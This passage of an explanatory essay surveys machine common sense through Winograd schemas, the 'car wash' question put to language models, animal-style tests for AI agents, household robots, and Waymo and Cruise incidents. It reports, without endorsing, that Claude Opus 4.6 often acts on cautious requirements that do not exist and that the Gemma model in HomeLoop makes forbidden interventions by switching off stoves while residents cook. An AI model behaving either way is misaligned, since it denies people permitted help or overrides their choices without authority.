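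At the only competition, in 2016, six programs answered a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions from books and other published text, and the best got 58% right. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the examples already published. Language models then raised the best score on a standard set of 273 schema sentences from 63.7% in 2018 to 90.1% in November 2019. The model that scored 90.1% had been fine-tuned on thousands of similar sentences, but OpenAI's GPT-3 soon scored 88.3% without such training. A language model can answer a schema question by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choosing the version to which it gives the higher probability.

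Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's founders, conclude that it was easy to mark and easy for people but did not adequately test common sense. Some schemas broke the rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. It is easy to tell what "it" means because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Other researchers counted 37 such sentences among the 273. These alone can't explain the 90.1% score, because a model that got all 37 right would still need to get about 89% of the others right. But scores also fell considerably when researchers used stricter marking and changed the training. The schemas had also been on the web for years, so some may have been in the models' training text.

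Kocijan and colleagues doubt that a model which has learned facts about size to resolve pronouns can use them for anything else, such as packing a suitcase. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in 2011, when he warned one of the founders that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence.

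Lenat was evidently wrong about what statistics could do, but the founders were also wrong to think a machine would have to solve the sentences the way people do.

### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Each recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that readers of the website Hacker News connected the mistake with the frame problem. The user had stated the distance but not the more important fact that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

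Days later, the company Opper, which sells access to AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 said to walk. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five said to drive every time, and 33 never did. The models that answered wrongly mostly said that walking a short distance saves fuel and helps the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for a bad reason, saying that walkers burn calories and that producing food causes pollution.

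Opper also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said drive. Of the 53 models, 46 did worse, but the human figure is surprisingly low. The participants chose between two buttons with no context, so some may have answered carelessly.

Others may have found the question ambiguous. It doesn't say where the car is, and people don't normally ask whether to walk unless walking is possible, so a charitable listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't excuse answers that recommend walking to save fuel and never mention where the car might be.

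### Testing the explanation

Opper blamed a learned association between short distances and walking, but did not test this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did, by changing the distance. They gave seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and a similar question about going to a coffee shop. For each distance *d*, they calculated

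*s*(*d*) = ln [*p*(walk) / *p*(drive)]

which is positive when the model favours walking. For coffee, *s* should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should always be negative, because the car has to be there whether the trip is short or long.

In all seven models, the car wash curve instead had much the same shape as the coffee curve, but lower:

*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee) + *δ*

The constant *δ* was negative in every model, so the need to bring the car made driving more probable. In six models, this effect was too small to outweigh the short distance, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, weighed the two in much the same way, but it always favoured driving, the right answer, because its preference for walking was weak whatever the destination. For coffee 10 metres away, its *s* was only 0.9, which makes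 walking about 2.5 times as probable as driving. Adding its *δ* of −2.5 gives −1.6, which makes walking only a fifth as probable as driving.

This is good evidence for Opper's explanation, but only for quick answers, because the models had to choose immediately. A model that reasons first might notice the problem.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested ten models, mostly stronger ones, on 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small change removes the hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A model that always picks the more cautious option would get the couch question right and the lamp question wrong. To avoid ambiguous questions, they kept only those on which at least four of five human raters agreed.

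| | Chose the cautious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The best model did as well as the raters, although the raters had an advantage because their agreement determined which questions stayed in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted on one that wasn't there. It would have ranked first of the ten models instead of fourth if every question had contained a requirement.

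Questions where something has to be at the destination were still the hardest. The models identified this requirement 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of question. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average, so the failure isn't limited to one badly worded question.

### Knowing the fact and going along anyway

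In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested whether models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to apply it. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could be used in a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, refused for the right reason 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 did so 27.1% of the time, and on another 44% of the requests it recognised the problem but carried on as if the plan would work.

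When Wu and colleagues asked such models about the same facts without the distracting task, the models usually answered correctly. This fits well with Brachman and Levesque's distinction between having everyday knowledge and using it. However, the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model got them wrong.

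A model that has the relevant knowledge might need only a reminder to use it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that one set of reasoning instructions got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts. The same instructions worked in at most 6 of 20 attempts inside longer prompts like those companies use in products. Li and colleagues tested three general reminders on four models, including one to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 pairings of reminder and model showed a clear improvement, and it was small. When reminded to list the conditions, GPT-5.4 inferred more requirements that didn't exist.

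### Newer models, and what they may have learned

In a later Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all said to drive and explained that the car had to be there. By then the question was famous. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro answered correctly and mentioned that most AI models fail the "car wash test", so it had evidently found the answer online. GPT-5.4 also said to drive in that poll, but in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, where the car wash was a five-minute walk away, it recommended walking for the exercise. When somebody put the original question inside computer code, 15 of 26 models chose walking, though some of them were old. These single answers prove little individually, but they are what one would expect if some models had learned the answer to this question without learning to check where the car is.

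Such failures may be rare overall. People share an absurd answer about a car wash and not the thousands of sensible answers about other errands, and the best model in Li and colleagues' test matched careful human raters. Someone who reads the advice and can laugh at it can reasonably treat the failures as unimportant. But they are concentrated in one kind of situation, so a model with a low overall error rate may still be wrong about half the time when somebody asks about tyres. The wrong answers are also as fluent as the right ones, as Mycin's advice on cholera was.

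The results best fit the idea that language models acquire common sense piecemeal. They have picked up far more everyday knowledge from text than Cyc's staff could type in, and they usually apply it, but whether they do in a given case can depend on a number or a turn of phrase. If that is right, training on famous failures will teach models to answer those questions but leave similar ones unsolved, much as KataGo learned to handle some rings and lost to others. If newer models have instead learned to check what a goal requires, they should do equally well on errands that nobody has written about. Li and colleagues' paired questions could distinguish these possibilities if somebody wrote new pairs for each generation of models. Their published results, like those of Wu and colleagues, don't include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

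## Physical common sense in animals, simulated agents and household robots

Cyc, the Winograd schemas and the car wash question all deal with common sense expressed in words. But the crow that bent a wire to reach food had no language, so some common sense must be possible without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues argued that this wordless kind comes first, and that AI researchers should test for it with tasks from animal psychology.

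### What comes before language

Shanahan and colleagues start from the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle". To understand it, you have to know what a rock is, which requires knowing what an object is. You also need some grasp of space and motion to know what falling is, and of cause and effect to connect the fall with the broken bottle. Many animals understand objects, space and cause to some degree, and Shanahan and colleagues think human common sense and language depend on the same understanding.

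Much of physical common sense follows from a few general principles. One is that solid things can't pass through a solid surface. That is why a squirrel has to crack a nut to eat it, why a person has to open the fridge to get at the food, and why a cup is useful for carrying things. An animal or machine that understood the principle could apply it to containers it had never seen. A squirrel's skill with nuts doesn't show that it understands the principle, because it may have inherited the habit or learned it by trial and error.

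The AI systems of the time seemed to lack such principles. DQN played many Atari games very well, but a change of background colour could disrupt its play, and nothing it learned in one game helped it with another. Shanahan and colleagues proposed training systems by reinforcement learning in simulated three-dimensional worlds, with coloured spheres as food, then testing them on tasks unlike any in their training. A system would pass only if it succeeded immediately or after a few attempts. Training a system on one style of container and testing it on another would not convince them. They left open whether any existing kind of neural network could pass.

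### A transparent cylinder and a moving cup

In the cylinder task, an experimenter puts food inside a transparent tube whose open ends are to the animal's left and right. The animal can see the food straight ahead but bumps into the wall of the tube if it moves directly toward it, so even an animal with good eyesight will fail if it only ever approaches what it wants. To get the food, it has to move sideways first, away from the food, and then reach in through one end.

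Another task tests whether an animal keeps track of something it can't see:

1. The experimenter puts food in the left-hand one of three opaque cups while the animal watches.
2. The experimenter swaps that cup with the empty one on the right. The animal sees the cups move but not the food.
3. The animal chooses a cup.

An animal that searches where it last saw the food will choose the left cup and find nothing. To choose correctly, it has to treat the food as still existing and moving with its container. Without the swap, the test would be much weaker, because an animal could pass by learning to go wherever food disappeared.

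Psychologists also vary such tasks to rule out simple habits. In one experiment, rooks learned to get food out of a tube by pulling a stick in the right direction. Pulling it the wrong way dropped the food into a trap. When the experimenters rearranged the parts, some rooks solved the new versions within a few trials, which suggests that they had learned something about how the trap worked and not just which way to pull.

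### The Animal-AI competition

In 2019 several of the same researchers ran a competition based on this idea. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated arena in which an agent sees the scene in front of it and can move forwards or backwards, or turn. Sixty teams had four months to train agents. They could build any practice arenas they liked but knew little about the tests, which were 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions.

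For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that steered towards patches the colour of food and away from patches the colour of harmful objects. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The averages cover only the entries that beat the simple program overall, and the last column gives the best result in each category.

| Kind of test | Tests | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
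|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory (mostly reaching food) | 162 | 57 | 61 | 76 |
| Choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze | 69 | 73 | 76 | 88 |
| Going round a barrier | 45 | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Mazes with many arms | 54 | 7 | 31 | 52 |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Waiting for a better reward | 30 | 32 | 29 | 50 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Keeping track of hidden objects | 90 | 0 | 8 | 26 |
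| Comparing quantities | 90 | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| Using tools | 126 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Changed colours and other surprises | 90 | 27 | 35 | 54 |
| Moving when the lights go out | 90 | 29 | 41 | 58 |

The agents were best at tests where they could see the food and go to it. Few could handle hidden objects, and nearly all failed at tool use. The average entry did worse than the simple program on tests of support and gravity. Many agents were so brittle that they failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, apparently because they had trained mainly with food on the ground.

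The winning developer, Denys Makoviichuk, watched how the agent behaved and adjusted its training accordingly. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards, which led the agent to seek out ramps. This was useful, but it was Makoviichuk, not the agent, who had worked out that ramps might matter.

### Children in the same arena

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the agents. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food and choosing between rewards, but the children were clearly better at everything harder. The two best agents each outscored only about a fifth of the children.

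The agents also had trouble with changes that shouldn't matter. They did much worse at a simple walk to the food when the walls and floor had odd colours. The competition winner got round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent started inside the Y and the food was at the point.

The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for their slower reactions, and they could watch a two-minute video and practise beforehand. Older children did not do reliably better than younger ones, but experience with video games seemed to help, so the scores partly reflect skill with the controls. The children also did badly at the tool-use tasks. Voudouris and colleagues warn against assuming that anything an animal can do is easy for a person. Children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook, as the crow did, until they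 are eight to ten.

### Language models in the arena

By 2024 researchers could put a general language model into the same arena without training it for the purpose. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the scene and replied with short commands, such as turn 90 degrees or go forward ten steps, and could also write down its thoughts.

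The models passed some of the easiest tasks and a few scattered harder ones. They never outperformed the ten best competition agents, and the children beat them at every level. The models' instructions included at least one of the relevant facts, that they could see through transparent walls but not walk through them. Adding a worked example with pictures made little difference overall.

Some of the failures had more to do with steering than with common sense. A model got a new picture only after it had finished a command, so it could turn all the way around without seeing food it had turned past. Models often lined up almost correctly and then narrowly missed. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task. As with ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can make it look less capable than it is. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*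 (2025), recommend the methods of animal psychology partly because they help researchers avoid both understating and overstating what AI can do.

Those three models are now several generations old, but a more recent test in a different simulated environment suggests that the problem has changed but not disappeared. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon controlled a simulated robot in four household tasks. It scored 83% on a measure of whether it had approached, lifted and released objects, but it completed none of the tasks, because the objects did not all end up where and how the instructions required. The same model had done very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Four tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but they are a reason not to assume that skill at improvising in a small grid world carries over to household tasks.

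Part of the difficulty may be predicting what objects will do. *PhysVista* (2026) used real and AI-generated videos to test models that take both images and text. The models were good at recognising what a video showed, but their grasp of how things move and what is physically possible was incomplete.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A real robot also has to cope with slippery plates, tangled sheets and homes that are all different. The leading method is to further train a model, already trained on images and text, to produce movements. The best-documented test of such a model in new homes is of π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

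*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of data from wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including recordings of robot arms fixed in place, laboratory tasks such as folding shirts, and captioned pictures from the web. The second stage also included examples of people talking a robot through a chore one step at a time.

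The finished model works in two steps. It first writes down what to do next, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements. In simplified notation,

*P*(*s*, *a* | *o*, *t*) = *P*(*s* | *o*, *t*) × *P*(*a* | *o*, *s*)

where *o* is what the robot observes, *t* is the whole task, *s* is the next step in words and *a* is the movement. If the model has a 90% chance of choosing a sensible step and an 80% chance of then carrying it out, it has a 72% chance of doing both. The whole task *t* does not appear in the last term. The movements therefore depend only on the chosen step and the scene, and if the model chooses a silly step, the arms may carry it out perfectly.

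Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts per task. They scored consistently well, but the score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50%. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's 2026 review for Epoch AI, the robots often don't succeed on the first try.

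In mock kitchens and bedrooms, Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well on these chores as one that had trained in the test rooms. Training in more places also made the model better at picking up kinds of object that were missing from its robot training. KataGo's developer had hoped for a similar effect from adding rings.

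Physical Intelligence has since produced π0.6 and π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Rivière and Denain report that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. The company gives success rates of 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged cables into the front of a computer and kept working when the robot was physically disturbed. Those skills are impressive, but they don't show how well the model would work in an unfamiliar home. Rivière and Denain found that for most household tasks, including cooking and watering plants, nobody had demonstrated a robot succeeding in an unfamiliar home by February 2026.

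### What counts as success

The largest test in unfamiliar homes comes from the robot manufacturer Figure AI. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the company's robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 such homes. This can't be compared directly with the higher scores for π0.5, because the standard was stricter. A half-finished task counted as a failure, as did any attempt in which somebody had to intervene for safety. If a robot succeeds at each of a chore's five steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 90% of the steps on average but finishes the whole chore only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

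Longer chores are harder partly for this reason. *RoboCasa365* (2026) provides 365 simulated household tasks in 2,500 kitchens. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes a robot model that succeeded in 78% of its attempts at the simpler tasks, such as closing a fridge. On chores with several steps, its success rate ranged from 90% for scrubbing a cutting board to 6% for packing identical lunches. The number of steps can't explain all of that range, since a robot packing identical lunches also has to remember what it put in the first one.

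Companies can use people to fill such gaps. 1X sells a humanoid robot, NEO, and a company expert remotely supervises it during chores it can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. In Brachman and Levesque's terms, the robot can fall back on the operator.

A test in only one home can also be misleading. In the simulated homes of *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's open model Gemma passed 11 of 20 tasks in the main house but failed 9 of those 11 in at least one other home. That measure is a little harsh, since a robot with a 90% chance of success in each of ten homes would still have a 65% chance of failing in at least one. More worryingly, in seven of the eight other homes where a resident was cooking, Gemma switched off the stove. It had made no such forbidden interventions in the main house. Hasselberger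 and Lott's cook ignored a fire, while Gemma intervened when it shouldn't have, but both misjudged what the situation called for.

### A mouse by any other name

Some robots fail at tasks they are physically able to do. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports tests of the π0.5 model on a real robot. When the instructions named the object, such as a computer mouse to be put on a plate, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. It failed in all 20 attempts when the instructions described the object instead, for instance as the thing that controls a cursor or that a child sleeps with, though it had just handled three of the four objects successfully. It also failed every time it had to pick the smallest object or the odd one out.

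Pigey, the researchers' own system, succeeded in every attempt with both kinds of instruction, so they were clear enough for a machine to follow. The test was small, and the developers of a competing system ran it. But π0.5 was built on a model trained on text and images from the web, where it had very probably encountered the fact that a mouse moves a cursor. If so, this is another case of a system having commonsense knowledge without using it.

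### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people perceive and move without noticing how complicated it is. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels hard because we aren't very good at it, and a machine may need less computing to match us. LeCun similarly says that AI lacks a house cat's understanding of the physical world.

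Mecattaf and colleagues joke that a language model can do your physics homework but might not find its way to the classroom. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but household robots still finished little more than half of their chores in the best large test.

But the paradox doesn't predict very well which physical tasks are hard. Robots already deliver meals, and driverless cars carry passengers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick up and move items with over 99% reliability. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference between tasks robots do well and tasks they don't to how much error a task allows and how predictable it is. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, whereas people keep rearranging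 their kitchens. When π0.5 fails to work out which object controls a cursor, or Gemma stops somebody's dinner cooking, the problem isn't perception or movement in Moravec's sense.

A simpler explanation for the contrast is the amount of available data. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written, while Black and colleagues had to collect their 400 hours of household data themselves. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve steadily as companies record more homes, as the experiment with 3 to 104 places suggests. Evolution may still explain why robots need so much data. Chicks a few days old can keep track of a hidden object, so they must either hatch with much of this ability or learn it extremely fast. Most of the Animal-AI agents could not do this after months of development.

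### Is a body necessary?

In 2020 Shanahan and colleagues suspected that a system trained only on text could never fully match human common sense, because nothing would connect its words with the things they describe. They pointed out that GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, struggled with inferences that people find easy. Mecattaf and colleagues add that people learn how the world works from many interactions with objects, starting in infancy.

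The results since then don't support the strongest version of this claim. In the tests with couches and lamps, the best language model chose as sensibly as careful human raters did, although it had no physical experience. Having a body isn't enough either, since some of the Animal-AI agents couldn't find food above eye level despite having simulated bodies and plenty of practice. The chicks are also hard to reconcile with the claim, because they have had hardly any physical experience of their own. They may have benefited from their ancestors' experience through natural selection, but in that case the experience doesn't have to be one's own, and a machine might benefit from other people's through text and video.

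Black and colleagues tested what each source of training data contributed to π0.5 by leaving sources out. Without the web pictures and text, the robot did its usual chores about as well as before, but was significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Without the data from other robots, it got worse at both. So the pictures and text helped it recognise objects, and the recordings of physical action also helped it handle them. Many of those recordings came from robots with different bodies, so the robot did not have to learn everything through its own body.

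Video may replace some of the robot data. Figure AI's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to walk to places in cluttered homes on spoken request, using only video filmed from people's own viewpoint. This is a company's account of its own product, and walking through a room tolerates more error than many other tasks. Learning to button a shirt that way would be more surprising, because a video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. With *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA also improved models' scores on questions about space, time and physics through further training, without giving them bodies. But the models answered in words, and a model that correctly describes how to hold an egg might still break one if it controlled a robot.

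The claim that common sense needs a body is therefore most plausible for skills that depend on touch and force, and least plausible for everyday judgements that people can put into words. Cases in between, such as realising that a pan is too full to carry safely, are harder to settle. To find out whether physical experience matters there, researchers could train one model on text alone, a second on text and video, and a third on text, video and robot data, then test all three on the same unfamiliar problems. Even the text-only model would draw indirectly on physical experience, because the people who wrote its training text had handled objects all their lives.

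## Driverless cars in situations nobody planned for

Driving is physically simpler than housework, because a car only has to steer, speed up and brake, ideally without touching anything. But a company can't rearrange the streets for its cars the way it can rearrange a warehouse for its robots, and the cars have to deal with children, police officers and roadworks. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities and had 4,488 of these taxis by November 2026.

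### How the cars drive

The software repeats the same cycle many times a second. It combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car and where the car is on a detailed map. It then predicts what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds, compares the paths the car could take, and picks one. For example, it might detect a cyclist approaching a parked van, predict that the cyclist will swing out to pass it, and slow down instead of overtaking.

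A simple planner could compare paths by adding up penalties, rather as Deep Blue added up the features of a chess position:

cost = *w*₁ × collision risk + *w*₂ × traffic rules broken + *w*₃ × obstruction of others + *w*₄ × delay

The car takes the path with the lowest penalty. Real planners are far more complicated, and much of their behaviour comes from training, but they also have to balance conflicting aims like these.

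Waymo classes its system as "Level 4" on a standard industry scale. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in certain areas or conditions, which make up its operational design domain.

A company can change this domain within hours. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Unlike Mycin, which gave no sign that cholera was beyond it, the car detected the danger, but it had no adequate response. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off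 faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

When a trip can't safely continue, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stop where it is least likely to cause or suffer a crash. That might be at the kerb, or in the middle of the lane if the brakes are failing. The car can also signal for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice but the car still does the driving.

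### A safe stop that did harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Then it set off again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why its robotaxi had struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* quotes Exponent's finding that the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian up to the first collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, after the taxi hit her, it failed to detect where she was and was wrong about both its own position and which part of the car had hit her.

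The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it followed its rule for such cases and pulled the car over, out of traffic. Pulling over is meant to make everyone safer, and it is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here it caused much of the harm.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better. A driver who sees someone fall in front of the car and disappear will assume the person is still there, probably under the car. The taxi's failure resembles the Animal-AI agents' trouble with hidden objects, although Exponent traced it to specific detection errors, not to a general inability.

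In November 2023 Cruise recalled its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges the department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. The chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

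### A city of dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

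Waymo's engineers had prepared for broken lights, where Brachman and Levesque had imagined a self-driving car waiting forever. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings.

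A human driver would have noticed that the shop windows and street lamps were dark as well, realised there was a power cut, and expected the next junction to be the same. They might have been nervous about crossing, but they wouldn't have needed to check with anyone at each junction. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross more decisively. In effect, the company now supplies the conclusion a person would have drawn from the dark windows. This should help in the next power cut, but perhaps not in other kinds of unexpected situations.

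### When every car needs help at once

Remote assistance relies on cars needing help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car requests help once every ten hours, the fleet makes 100 requests an hour. Five assistants who each need a minute per request can handle 300 an hour, three times as many as they receive.

Now suppose that in a power cut each moving car sends one question an hour. Questions start arriving at 1,000 an hour, more than three times as fast as the assistants can answer them. Waiting cars send no more questions, so the queue stops growing when only 300 cars are still moving and sending 300 questions an hour. The other 700 are stuck, waiting an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes for an answer. Seventeen assistants could keep up, but for most of the year twelve or more of them would have nothing to do.

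Stopping also becomes unsafe when enough cars do it. Dozens of taxis waiting at junctions with their hazard lights on can block fire engines from a district, even though each car is following a cautious rule and would only be a nuisance on its own. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It blames the gridlock mainly on the dark traffic signals, which is plausible, since the city had advised everyone to stay at home.

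### Stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the arm goes back in. Waymo's cars had learned to stop, but in September 2025 some of them began moving again too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. The cars also had features that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had long caused no trouble. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

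The simple planner above can reproduce the mistake. Suppose it gives a penalty of 8 for passing a stopped school bus and 10 for blocking a priority vehicle. Normally the car isn't blocking anything, so waiting carries almost no penalty and the car waits. If the planner wrongly predicts that the bus driver wants to move, the penalty is 10 for waiting and 8 for passing, so the car passes. The planner still has the rule about school buses, but the penalty for blocking outweighs it. Language models made a similar mistake when they gave more weight to the short distance to the car wash than to the need to bring the car.

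An attentive driver would have had no doubt. A bus with its stop arm out is staying where it is, and the arm is out because children may be about to cross. Anyone who knows this can tell that getting out of the bus's way would defeat the purpose of the rule.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo changed the software in all affected cars so that they no longer put avoiding an obstruction ahead of waiting for the bus. In December it formally recalled 3,067 cars, though none had to go back to a workshop. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school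 bus passings in Texas* reports that schools in Austin had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least three came after the software change, according to The Washington Times (2025).

A remote assistant's mistake led to another violation on 12 January 2026, after the automated system had initially responded more cautiously than nearby drivers. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, while three others drove past. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus with the stop arms still out. NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger cars.

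In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. That doesn't prove the repair failed. The original fault lasted about two months, while the later reports may cover a much longer period, and the January incident shows that not all of them had the same cause. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026.

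### Cones, closures and police officers

Waymo's main difficulty in 2026 was with closed freeway lanes. In April its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," passenger Elliot Slade told reporters (The Washington Times, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, and some may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

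Human drivers treat a row of cones as a wall, even though there is plenty of room to drive between them. Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when uncertain. Its cars returned to the freeways on 25 June.

But the incursions started again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove on to the shoulder to try to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that on 11 November the California DMV barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere.

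Later that month Waymo recalled its whole fleet twice on one day. One recall was for the closed lanes, and by the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault that a software update had already corrected.

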